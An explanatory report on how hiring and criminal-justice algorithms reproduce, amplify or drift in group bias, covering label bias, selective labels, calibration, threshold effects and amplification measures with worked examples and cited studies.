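# Bias amplification and model drift in AI systems used for hiring and criminal justice

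## How the systems work and how their errors are counted

Bias amplification occurs when the difference between groups in a system's output is larger than the difference in a stated baseline, usually the system's training data. Model drift is a change over time in a deployed system's outputs, accuracy or group differences, whether or not anyone has changed its code. Both matter in hiring and criminal justice because software in these fields often learns from records of unequal treatment, and its output influences who gets an interview, who waits for trial in jail and whom the police arrest.

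Surveys disagree on how common such software is in hiring. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 poll for the careers company Resume Genius, in which 79 per cent of 1,000 hiring managers said their companies use AI somewhere in recruitment and 35 per cent said they use it to screen or rank applications. Rework reports that a survey by SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, put the share of organisations using AI in recruiting at 27 per cent. The higher figure comes from a company that sells to job seekers, and neither poll shows how much the software influences hiring decisions.

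### Four kinds of system

A résumé ranker gives each job application a numerical score. Developers train it on past applicants whose outcomes are known. The program finds combinations of inputs associated with the recorded outcome (the label) and uses them to score new applicants, a method called supervised learning. Recruiters then read applications starting with the highest-ranked. The plaintiffs in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a class action brought in California in January 2026, allege that Eightfold, a large vendor, adds data from career sites and applicants' devices to what people submit, and scores each applicant from 0 to 5. They also allege that employers often discard low-ranked candidates before anyone reads their applications. If so, the score alone eliminates those candidates, and recruiters choose only among those ranked near the top.

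General language models work differently because nobody has trained them on the employer's own records. The employer writes an instruction, adds the job advertisement and a résumé, and receives text. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models by telling them to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether a candidate should go on to a phone screen. A one-word answer gives the employer no score or threshold to inspect. The direction of racial bias reversed across model generations, so an employer who accepts a routine upgrade may get a screener with a different bias.

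Risk scores in criminal justice are often much simpler. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use statewide before trial, is a points table based on nine facts about age, the current charge, criminal history and missed court dates. It does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which provides guidance and training on the tool, explains that seven of the nine facts feed a score from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, four feed a similar score for failure to appear in court, and five determine whether the person gets a "violence flag". A local policy table, the release conditions matrix, then matches the scores to conditions of release, and the judge decides. The points are based on about 750,000 cases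 from roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. The people assessed, the policing and the local matrix can vary while the points stay fixed, so APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) advises courts to validate the tool locally, before use or after one year, and to repeat the test every few years.

Judges and parole officers use COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, and probation services use similar scores to decide how closely to supervise someone. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes "off-label" use, in which a tool built to predict future crime helps a court set the length of a sentence. A validation study done for bail decisions does not show that a tool works for sentencing. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) rest on the same premise, that a technology raises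 different questions depending on who uses it, what they use it for and whom it affects.

Some facial analysis products classify the face in an image, for instance by gender or by whether the person is smiling. The police mostly use the software to find a match. It turns a face from a camera into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for stored photographs, and returns the most similar people, usually with a similarity score. An officer or examiner then decides whether to pursue any of these people, and a false match can put an innocent person among them. Employers also collect facial data. In a survey in HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process*, 58 per cent of the companies that use AI for interviews said they gather facial recognition data, though a trade-press survey is weak evidence for the exact share.

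### From a record to a decision

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built a résumé ranker from the files of a Fortune 500 firm that recruits consultants, analysts and data scientists. They ran it only on past applications, so it did not affect who got an interview. It is a good example because they describe every stage.

The training records were 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017. Recruiters had turned down about 95 per cent of applicants on the résumé alone, so the firm had interview results for only about one applicant in twenty. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It can introduce bias before any modelling starts. If recruiters passed over good candidates from one group, the records contain no outcomes that would correct the mistake.

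The inputs included degrees, elite universities, internships, work history, referrals, race and gender. Deleting race and gender would not have kept information about them out of the model. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that many inputs that each correlate slightly with group membership can together identify the group quite accurately, and a model trained without the sensitive field will use them as a substitute.

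The label was whether the applicant would be hired if interviewed. At this firm, a hire required a vote by the hiring team and the candidate's acceptance. Team members graded candidates on technical skills, communication and cultural fit. The label therefore measures the firm's judgement, including any prejudice in it, and measures job performance only indirectly. Using arrest as a label for crime has the same weakness, because arrests also depend on where the police look.

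Li and colleagues used these materials to fit a regression that drops inputs that add little and scores each applicant by their estimated probability of being hired. For a group with few past interviews, the estimate is based on few cases. When a model is tuned for overall accuracy, errors on a small group lower that accuracy only slightly.

The number of interview slots set the threshold. With places for about one applicant in twenty, only those at the very top of the ranking are selected, so a modest difference in average scores between two groups can produce a large difference in their selection rates. In real use, a recruiter would then read the ranked list and might follow or overrule it. Li and colleagues cite a study of software hiring in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé, leaving little time to find reasons to overrule the ranking.

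On the later applications, the model would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 9.4 per cent under the human recruiters to 4.2 per cent. It was also better at picking applicants the firm would hire, with an estimated hiring rate of 32 per cent, against 10 per cent for the recruiters' picks. A second model, which gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, raised the Black and Hispanic share to 24.3 per cent, with an estimated hiring rate of 27 per cent. Much of the drop to 4.2 per cent therefore came from the first model's design, and the firm's hiring history did not make it inevitable.

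Each of these stages can also change after release. Between the training period and the test period, the share of the firm's applicants who had attended an American college rose from 75 to 80 per cent, and the share with a referral fell from 14 to 11 per cent. The researchers added the outcomes of selected applicants to the training data as they went, so the model kept changing too. A firm can rewrite its interview rubric or offer fewer interviews, a vendor can replace the model, and recruiters can start to trust a ranking they used to check.

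Auditors tend to focus on the data and the model. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, argues that this focus overlooks human and institutional sources of bias. The right remedy also depends on the source of the bias. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, adding records of women helps a model that misses women's heart attacks because it was trained on too few cases, but it doesn't help a hiring model whose labels are biased human ratings, because the new records carry the same bias.

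### Counting errors in one table

In an invented example, 200 people awaiting trial, 100 in each of two groups, receive risk scores. The court releases all of them and later counts who was rearrested.

| Score: predicted chance of rearrest | Group A: people | Group A: rearrested | Group B: people | Group B: rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 70 | 14 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
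| All | 100 | 50 | 100 | 32 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 50 per cent in Group A and 32 per cent in Group B. Suppose the court sets its threshold at 40 per cent. It flags everyone above the threshold as high risk, 60 people in Group A and 30 in Group B, and makes them report weekly.

- Selection rate is the share who get the favourable decision, here release without weekly reporting. It is 40 out of 100 in Group A (40 per cent) and 70 out of 100 in Group B (70 per cent).
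- False positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags. In Group A, 50 people were not rearrested and the court had flagged 18 of them (36 per cent). In Group B it had flagged 12 of 68 (18 per cent).
- False negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag: 8 of 50 in Group A (16 per cent) and 14 of 32 in Group B (44 per cent).
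- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome: 42 of 60 in Group A (70 per cent) and 18 of 30 in Group B (60 per cent).
- Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequency, and one checks it row by row. Of the people scored at 20 per cent, 8 of 40 and 14 of 70 were rearrested, which is 20 per cent in both groups. The other two rows also agree exactly.

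This score is therefore perfectly calibrated for both groups, but a member of Group A who does not go on to offend is twice as likely to be on weekly reporting as one in Group B. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, states the general rule that when base rates differ, a calibrated model will have different error rates for different groups. The score's defenders and critics can therefore both cite correct figures.

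Calibration does not guarantee equal positive predictive value either, as statistics lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon also point out. The flagged people in Group A are mostly 80s, while those in Group B are mostly 50s, so a flag is more likely to be correct in Group A.

Moving the threshold also changes the error rates, even though the scores stay the same. At a threshold of 60 per cent, positive predictive value is 80 per cent in both groups. False positive rates fall to 16 and 3 per cent, so the ratio between them grows from two to more than five, and false negative rates rise to 36 and 75 per cent. An audit that reports error rates without the threshold is therefore almost useless.

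The same table can describe hiring if "rearrested" becomes "would do the job well", "flagged" becomes "shortlisted", and the threshold returns to 40 per cent. The favourable decision now lies above the threshold, so the selection rates become 60 and 30 per cent, and the group that did better before does worse. A false negative is now a good candidate turned away, which happens to 16 per cent of the good candidates in Group A and 44 per cent in Group B. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion, which can be avoided by writing down what counts as a positive before computing anything.

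Real audits seldom have a table this complete. If the court had detained the people it flagged, nobody would know which of them would have been rearrested, and an employer does not see how rejected applicants would have performed. An auditor can calculate selection rates from the decisions alone, but the other measures also require outcomes. If some outcomes are missing, the auditor has to estimate them or report that they are missing.

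### Reproduction, amplification and drift

People often say "the algorithm is biased" when they mean one of three separate things.

A system reproduces a past inequality when its output shows the same gap as the baseline. Suppose recruiters used to interview 20 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women. A ranker trained on their decisions reproduces that inequality if it recommends the same percentages, and amplifies it if the gap grows, for example to 24 per cent of men and 6 per cent of women. A system has drifted when its behaviour differs from its own earlier behaviour, as when the ranker recommends 20 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women in its first year, but 20 per cent of men and 14 per cent of women in its third.

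The drift in that last example narrowed the gap, but drift can also widen it or leave it unchanged while accuracy falls. Showing drift requires evidence from at least two dates. Amplification can be present on the day of release, and showing it requires a baseline, which the auditor has to name. Two baselines can both be legitimate and answer different questions. For example, the 4.2 per cent that Li and colleagues found looks like amplification when compared with the 9.4 per cent whom recruiters interviewed. But the model learned to predict hiring, and Black and Hispanic candidates made up under 5 per cent of the firm's hires, so against that baseline the figure looks much more like reproduction.

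An auditor first checks what the training records measure, because error rates mean little if the label is wrong, and then compares group differences in the model's output with those in its data. The auditor next counts the system's errors, using different methods for facial analysis, criminal risk scores and hiring tools. The audit then tests how judges and recruiters use the output, and whether their decisions become new training data and create a feedback loop. The auditor can use these findings to work out why a deployed system has changed, and to set up monitoring so that the owner knows when to correct or withdraw it.

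## Checking what the training records measure

An employer wants to know who would do a job well, and a court wants to know who would commit a crime if released. Training records rarely contain either fact. They show whom a firm hired and whom the police arrested, so auditors start by checking how well those records stand in for the outcome the decision is about. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the term label bias for a recorded outcome that differs systematically from the outcome of interest. Random errors do less harm. If clerks mistyped one outcome in fifty at random, a model could still learn roughly the right pattern from a large file. But if errors are more common for one group, the model learns them as part of the pattern, and adding more records of the same kind doesn't correct it.

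Later checks cannot make up for skipping this one. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) points out that the usual accuracy measures assume the labels are true. If the labels are wrong, those measures show only how well the model repeats the errors.

### Labels that record a past decision

A model trained on "was hired", like the ranker that Li and colleagues built, learns to imitate the firm's own choices, prejudices included.

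The best-known case is Amazon's recruiting tool. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the original Reuters report, relies on five unnamed people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data was ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

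By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool did not rate candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common skills such as programming languages, and favoured verbs like "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' résumés. Amazon neutralised the particular terms it had found, but the models could still have discriminated in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

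Dastin does not report what outcome the models predicted, and the cause of the bias depends on it. If they predicted who was hired, a mostly male pool would not by itself lower the score for "women's". Applicants with that word on their résumés must also have been hired less often than similar applicants without it, which would suggest that the bias came from the recruiters. If the models scored resemblance to past résumés, the word's rarity could be enough to lower the score. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, takes the second view and says such a method is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce. That is plausible, but nobody outside Amazon can confirm it.

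There are no published selection rates either, so one cannot tell whether the tool amplified the old imbalance or only reproduced it. Its effect on real applicants is also unclear. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely solely on them. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

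Some current tools may not use a hiring label at all. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that turns the résumé and the job advertisement into two lists of numbers and scores how similar they are. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, regard this design as representative of modern matching systems. An auditor of such a tool should ask which examples of "similar" texts the developer trained it on. If those examples came from recruiters' earlier choices, the tool has still learned from past decisions, even without a hiring label.

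### Labels that stand in for something else

Arrest is the standard proxy for crime. The following invented example shows what can go wrong even if the model is perfect. The example assumes that nobody commits more than one offence during the period and that the police arrest no innocent people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who offend | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
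| Share of offences that lead to arrest | 50% | 25% |
| People arrested | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| People who offend without arrest | 100 | 150 |

Suppose a court has a tool that flags exactly the 150 people whom the police will arrest. The tool rates Group A as twice as risky as Group B, although the two groups offend equally often. When tested against the arrest data, it has no false positives or false negatives in either group.

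When judged by who actually offended, the same tool misses 100 of 200 offenders in Group A (50 per cent) and 150 of 200 in Group B (75 per cent). Of the people it clears, 11 per cent in Group A and 16 per cent in Group B have offended. The auditor cannot calculate these figures from the arrest file, because 250 of the offences are missing from it.

The inputs have the same problem. At these arrest rates, one past arrest represents an average of two offences in Group A and four in Group B. If one person from each group has the same arrest record, they have probably committed different numbers of offences, and a tool that gives them the same score treats the person from Group A too harshly.

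People can disagree about whether a risk score is biased because they are judging it against different outcomes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes COMPAS as unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffence. Auditors have to state in their report which of these outcomes they tested the score against.

### How far arrests track offending

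Measuring the gap between conduct and enforcement requires a record of conduct that does not come from the police. Phone location data provides an unusually good one for speeding. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used this data to measure the speeds of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed. Tickets are very different from arrests, but the study shows that enforcement records can differ by race even when conduct is the same.

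For drugs, researchers have to rely on what people report in surveys. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) divides the incidents that police recorded by an estimate of how often people used the drug. In 1,494 of 2,083 counties, the resulting enforcement rate was more than twice as high for Black people as for white people. Young Black men reported buying marijuana in public more often than young white men, which exposes them more to the police. When the researchers counted days of public purchase instead of days of use, the number of counties with a disparity that large fell to 574. Buying habits therefore explain part of the disparity, but much of it remains.

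Butcher and colleagues also found that the disparity had grown in most counties over a decade, and had grown most in states that legalised marijuana. A marijuana arrest in an old training file may therefore mean something different from one made today.

Defenders of risk scores reply that the scores can use arrests for violence, because police have less discretion over these arrests than over arrests for minor crimes. The racial make-up of the people arrested also roughly matches that of the offenders whom victims describe in surveys. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) reports racial differences in serious offending and in victimisation, which it connects to structural racism across society. Police decisions therefore do not explain the whole racial gap in arrests for violence.

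In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this reply on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table gives the percentage of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
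|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73 | 67 |
| Rape | 27 | 25 |
| Robbery | 36 | 19 |
| Aggravated assault | 62 | 44 |
| Simple assault | 57 | 43 |

The gaps run in the opposite direction from those for marijuana, and much of the difference is geographical. Police made arrests in 26 per cent of simple assaults in Memphis, compared with 54 per cent in Nashville. Within each city the rates for Black and white offenders were similar, but 89 per cent of the offenders in Memphis were Black, against 57 per cent in Nashville. A score trained on both cities' arrests would tend to understate the risk of people from Memphis. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into minor violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. They cannot separate these explanations with their data. The data also leave out crimes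 that never reached the police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent incidents.

The reply is therefore strongest for murder, where the racial gap is small and most cases end in arrest. But the dataset included only 9,181 murders and manslaughters, while about 94 per cent of the incidents were assaults. Unless the developer has narrowed it, a label called "violent rearrest" mostly measures assault, the offence for which the arrest rate varies so much from place to place. For rape, arrest is almost equally rare for both groups, so a score trained on arrests can understate the risk that sex offenders pose.

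An "any rearrest" label mixes all these offences, and its net bias depends on the local mix, so there is no standard correction. The review *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024) found that little research had tried to measure how much bias arrest records cause in risk scores.

### Why deleting race or sex leaves proxies in place

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) calculated four scores for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. None of the scores uses race, ethnicity or gender as an input. The researchers first compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrest records, and found only small differences.

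They then estimated the offences missing from the records. In national surveys, people report their own drug use and drink-driving, and victims report other crimes. The researchers used these reports to make a rough estimate of the chance of arrest for each offence and group, then divided arrests by that chance to estimate total offences. For example, 50 arrests at a one-in-four chance imply 200 offences, 150 of them unrecorded. They assigned the unrecorded offences at random to people in the group, with more going to those with more arrests for the same crime. Then they matched people again, this time on estimated offences.

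The table gives the average amount by which Black people scored higher than matched white people, as a percentage of each score's range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

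On the PSA's six-point scale for a new arrest, 7.1 per cent is about a third of a point. That is modest for one person, but it could matter near a threshold. Counting past arrests makes the score reflect differences in enforcement, even though it has no field for race. Even the score for violence shows the effect, perhaps because it includes a person's wider criminal history.

These figures are estimates that depend on assumptions. The surveys are national, but the people studied come from one county. The main results assume that people with an arrest record committed all the offences, and a less extreme assumption gave slightly smaller gaps. The increase for Black people persisted across the settings the researchers tried. The results for Hispanic people were too unstable to support a conclusion.

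An auditor with group data can directly check how much a score reveals about group membership. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model predicts its label better than it predicts a characteristic it should not measure. On data from Broward County, Florida, the AUC, the usual accuracy measure, was only slightly lower for race and for being under 25 than for rearrest. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Close AUCs don't prove a fault, since groups can differ in the outcome itself, but they are a good reason to examine each input.

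Neighbourhood is an input that should be checked this way. If two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where there are many more police, that person has probably committed fewer offences. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, that person is also less likely to offend again, but more likely to be rearrested. A model trained on arrests will therefore use neighbourhood to raise that person's risk score when it should lower it.

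Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule. If, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, an extra input goes with more recorded arrests but less actual offending, or the reverse, leaving it out improves the prediction of offending. They prove this for models in which the input adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Leaving it out also makes the prediction of arrest worse, so a developer who tests only against arrests will keep the input. The rule is relevant to tools such as OxRec, a reoffending score that uses neighbourhood and income.

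Nobody can observe how location relates to actual offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony cases from one large US county and simulated future offending under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than otherwise similar people, and worse when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Medicine allows a firmer test because some datasets include both spending on care, which is the proxy, and a measure of illness. When researchers removed past costs and demographic details from a model trained on spending, it found more of the sickest patients and enrolled more Black patients.

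### Outcomes that nobody recorded

The selective labels problem arises when past refusals leave outcomes unrecorded. It affects a model's testing as much as its training, because the test data come from the decision process that the new system is meant to improve, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

The resulting error can favour either group. Suppose recruiters held women to a higher standard than men when choosing whom to interview. The few women with recorded results would then be unusually strong, and their success rate would overstate that of all female applicants. If recruiters instead misjudged which women were promising, the recorded results could understate that rate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research that found the same problem in lending, where tests on approved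 borrowers misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models for all applicants.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes how developers often treat the cases with recorded outcomes as if they represented everyone. Lenders also use "reject inference", which fills in estimated outcomes for the people they refused. Another common correction gives extra weight to recorded cases that resemble the missing ones, but it fails if a court has never released anyone of a certain kind, because there are no similar cases to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often don't work even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. Their alternative uses cases on which experts consistently agree,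 and records a bad outcome for a person whom several experts would all have refused. This is sensible when the experts are right, but any prejudice they share can enter the training records as a bad outcome.

Differences between judges offer better evidence. Suppose a court assigns cases almost at random, so that a strict and a lenient judge each see 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 12 are rearrested. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 27 are rearrested. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would, the extra 30 people account for 15 rearrests, a rate of 50 per cent, compared with 20 per cent among those the strict judge released. The outcomes for the ten defendants the lenient judge detained are unknown, so the rate for all 100 lies between 27 and 37 per cent. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023)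 develops this approach, which earlier studies of bail had used.

An employer can more simply interview a small random sample of the applicants whom the ranking would reject. This takes some interview time but provides the missing outcomes directly. A court can hardly release people at random, so it may have to accept a range of estimates. Without a step like one of these, a system retrained on its own decisions will keep missing the same outcomes.

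### What to ask for, and what a refusal means

No label is perfect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which deals with data documentation for the EU's AI Act, calls measurement bias inevitable and regards it as most serious when it tilts the label against a vulnerable group. The auditor therefore needs enough material to judge the size and direction of the error:

- The exact definition of the label, who recorded it and between which dates, with any change in law, policing or hiring practice since then.
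- Label rates by group, place and year. For arrests, these should be split by offence, and by whether a victim reported the crime or a patrol discovered it.
- The number of cases with no outcome, by group and by the decision that removed them, and the method the developer used to fill the gaps.
- All the inputs, including those the developer deleted, and a separate file of group membership for testing.
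- Some evidence about the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a smaller sample, or, if that is impossible, simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions. For a hiring tool, the sample might be work results for people the firm hired, though managers' ratings can carry the same prejudice as the original decision.

A vendor may decline, citing privacy or trade secrecy. Privacy is a fair reason to withhold names, but hardly to withhold the definition of a label or a table of totals. If the vendor says the figures do not exist, probably nobody has made this check.

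A refusal leaves no support for the claim that the system predicts job performance or crime, though it does not prove that the label is biased. An auditor who knows only that the label is arrest can still report how well the score predicts arrest, using the word "arrest" rather than "crime". If the label is also secret, error rates have no clear meaning, and the auditor should report that the system's validity is unproven. The employer or court then has no good basis for relying on the score, however accurate the vendor says it is.

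## Measuring whether a model amplifies the bias in its data

Once the auditor knows what the labels measure, they can check whether the model's output is more unequal than the labels. To do this, they subtract the gap between groups in a baseline from the gap in the output. The result depends heavily on which baseline the auditor picks and on how the employer or court turns scores into decisions.

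### Choosing the baseline

In a hypothetical pilot, a firm interviews every applicant and later gives them all a trial task. It trains a model on the interviewers' ratings. The model recommends 30 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, a gap of 15 percentage points.

| Baseline | Men | Women | Gap | Model's gap compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels: interviewers rated the applicant "strong" | 32% | 14% | 18 points | 3 points smaller |
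| Earlier human decisions: recruiters would have shortlisted the applicant | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 5 points larger |
| True outcomes: the applicant did well on the trial task | 25% | 25% | 0 points | 15 points larger |

Every row is correct. The vendor can truthfully claim that its model is slightly less unequal than its training data. Applicants can reply that women did better under the recruiters, and that the trial task gives no reason for any gap.

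A real model's amplification score also depends on the baseline used. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) tested how FitBERT, an early language model that fills in blanks in sentences, matches pronouns to occupations. They scored the same outputs against three baselines. The score was 0.137 against an equal split of "he" and "she", 0.037 against Wikipedia, one of the sources of the model's training text, and −0.125 against US labour statistics. The negative score would suggest that the model had reduced the bias.

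*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses a different baseline, suited to error rates. It compares the gap between groups' error rates under one model trained on everybody with the gap under separate models trained on each group. Suppose the separate models make errors on 10 per cent of men and 14 per cent of women, while the joint model makes errors on 9 and 17 per cent. The gap doubles from 4 to 8 points, so the ratio is 2. Any ratio above 1 counts as amplification. The ratio measures the effect of pooling the groups, but it cannot detect unfair labels, because all the models learn from the same ones.

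An auditor should also have the model shortlist as many candidates as the recruiters did, because otherwise two measures of bias can change in opposite directions. Suppose recruiters shortlisted 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, and a model shortlists 12 per cent of men and 6 per cent of women. The gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 6, but a woman's chance of being shortlisted has fallen from two thirds of a man's to half.

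### How a threshold widens a gap

A model can be perfectly calibrated to its data and still widen a gap between groups. Suppose recruiters used to shortlist 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, and new applications contain little useful information beyond a proxy for sex, such as membership of a sports club. The model's best estimate of the chance of being shortlisted is then 30 per cent for every man and 20 per cent for every woman, which matches the past rates. If the employer shortlists everyone with an estimate above 25 per cent, it shortlists every man and no women, and the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 100.

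A lottery that gave each applicant their predicted chance would shortlist about 30 men and 20 women, as before. The lottery and the rule use the same scores, so all the extra inequality comes from the rule.

Employers more often have a fixed number of places. If there are 50, the ranking gives them all to men, and which men get them is arbitrary because they are tied. The recruiters would have shortlisted about 15 of those 50 men. If a lottery picked 30 men and 20 women instead, the recruiters would have shortlisted about 13 of them, 9 men and 4 women. Excluding every woman therefore gives the employer about two more people whom the recruiters would have shortlisted.

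The threshold can also hide a gap. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the same model shortlists nobody, so the gap disappears. An amplification figure, like an error rate, therefore means little without the threshold at which it was measured.

Better inputs reduce the effect. Suppose the applicants also take a skills test, which 40 of the men and 20 of the women pass. Recruiters used to shortlist 60 per cent of people who passed and 10 per cent of people who failed, whatever their sex, so they again shortlisted 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. The 25 per cent rule now selects exactly the 40 men and 20 women who passed.

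| What the model can see | Predicted chances | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy for sex | 30% or 20% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| A fairly informative test | 60% or 10% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| An input that predicts recruiters perfectly | 100% or 0% | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

In this set-up, the new gap equals the old gap divided by the difference between the two predicted chances, so a 10-point gap with a difference of 0.5 becomes a 20-point gap. As the test improves, the difference approaches 1 and the amplification approaches zero.

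*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) gives a general proof that when software assigns people to their most likely category based on calibrated predictions, the bias added by this step is never larger than the average error of the predictions. At the lowest accuracy, the software assigns no one to the smaller categories. A developer who removes a useful input for fairness but leaves the proxies in may therefore make amplification worse.

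### Separating the score from the threshold

In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) turn this into a method for separating the part of a gap that comes from the model's score from the part that comes from the threshold. In their hiring example, a firm used to hire 51 per cent of men and 49 per cent of women. If it now hires only applicants whose predicted chance of being hired is above 50 per cent, it hires all the men and none of the women. Of the resulting 100-point gap, 2 points come from the score and 98 from the threshold.

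Each person's "margin complement" is the decision (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus the score. In the shortlisting example above, it is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 for a man and 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 for a woman. The difference, 90 points, is how much the threshold added to the 10-point gap already in the scores. To calculate this, an auditor needs only each group's average score and selection rate.

The causal part of the method is used to examine how sex is related to the result. Sex can affect the result directly, or indirectly through something it influences, such as a qualification. The relationship can also be what Plecko and Bareinboim call spurious, when sex and the result are both associated with a background factor such as age.

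A hypothetical example based on their model shows why this is useful. Among applicants to a firm, 50 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men have a doctorate. The firm used to hire 70 per cent of women and 72 per cent of men with doctorates, and 10 per cent of women and 12 per cent of men without. Overall, it hired 40 per cent of women and 48 per cent of men. Of that 8-point gap, 2 points were a direct effect of gender and 6 came from the difference in doctorates. A model that learns these rates and hires everyone whose predicted chance of being hired is above 50 per cent takes all the applicants with doctorates, so it hires 50 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men. This removes the direct gap but widens the gap due to doctorates from 6 points to 10.

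American discrimination law lets an employer use a criterion that disadvantages one group if the business needs it. Plecko and Bareinboim propose two versions of that defence. Under "weak" business necessity, the firm could keep the 6 points that reflect past outcomes but could not add 4 more with a threshold. Under "strong" necessity, it could keep all 10. The proposal is for regulators, but it is sensible to ask employers now whether they can justify their cut-off separately, because a good reason for asking for a doctorate does not justify the cut-off.

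The division into pathways depends on a causal diagram and assumes that the diagram omits no important common cause. Two auditors who draw the diagram differently can get different answers. The simpler split between score and threshold doesn't need a diagram, so it's safer to report first.

### The formulas

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the measure that most later work starts from. They studied software that labels the activity in a photograph and the sex of the person doing it. For an activity *o* and a group *g*, they count how often the two occur together, *c(o, g)*, and calculate a bias score:

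b(o, g) = c(o, g) ÷ [c(o, men) + c(o, women)]

In the training photographs, women made up about 66 per cent of the people cooking. In the trained model's predictions they made up 84 per cent, so the bias score rose by 0.18. The overall measure is an average of such changes:

mean amplification = (1 ÷ number of activities) × Σ [b(o, g) in predictions − b(o, g) in training data]

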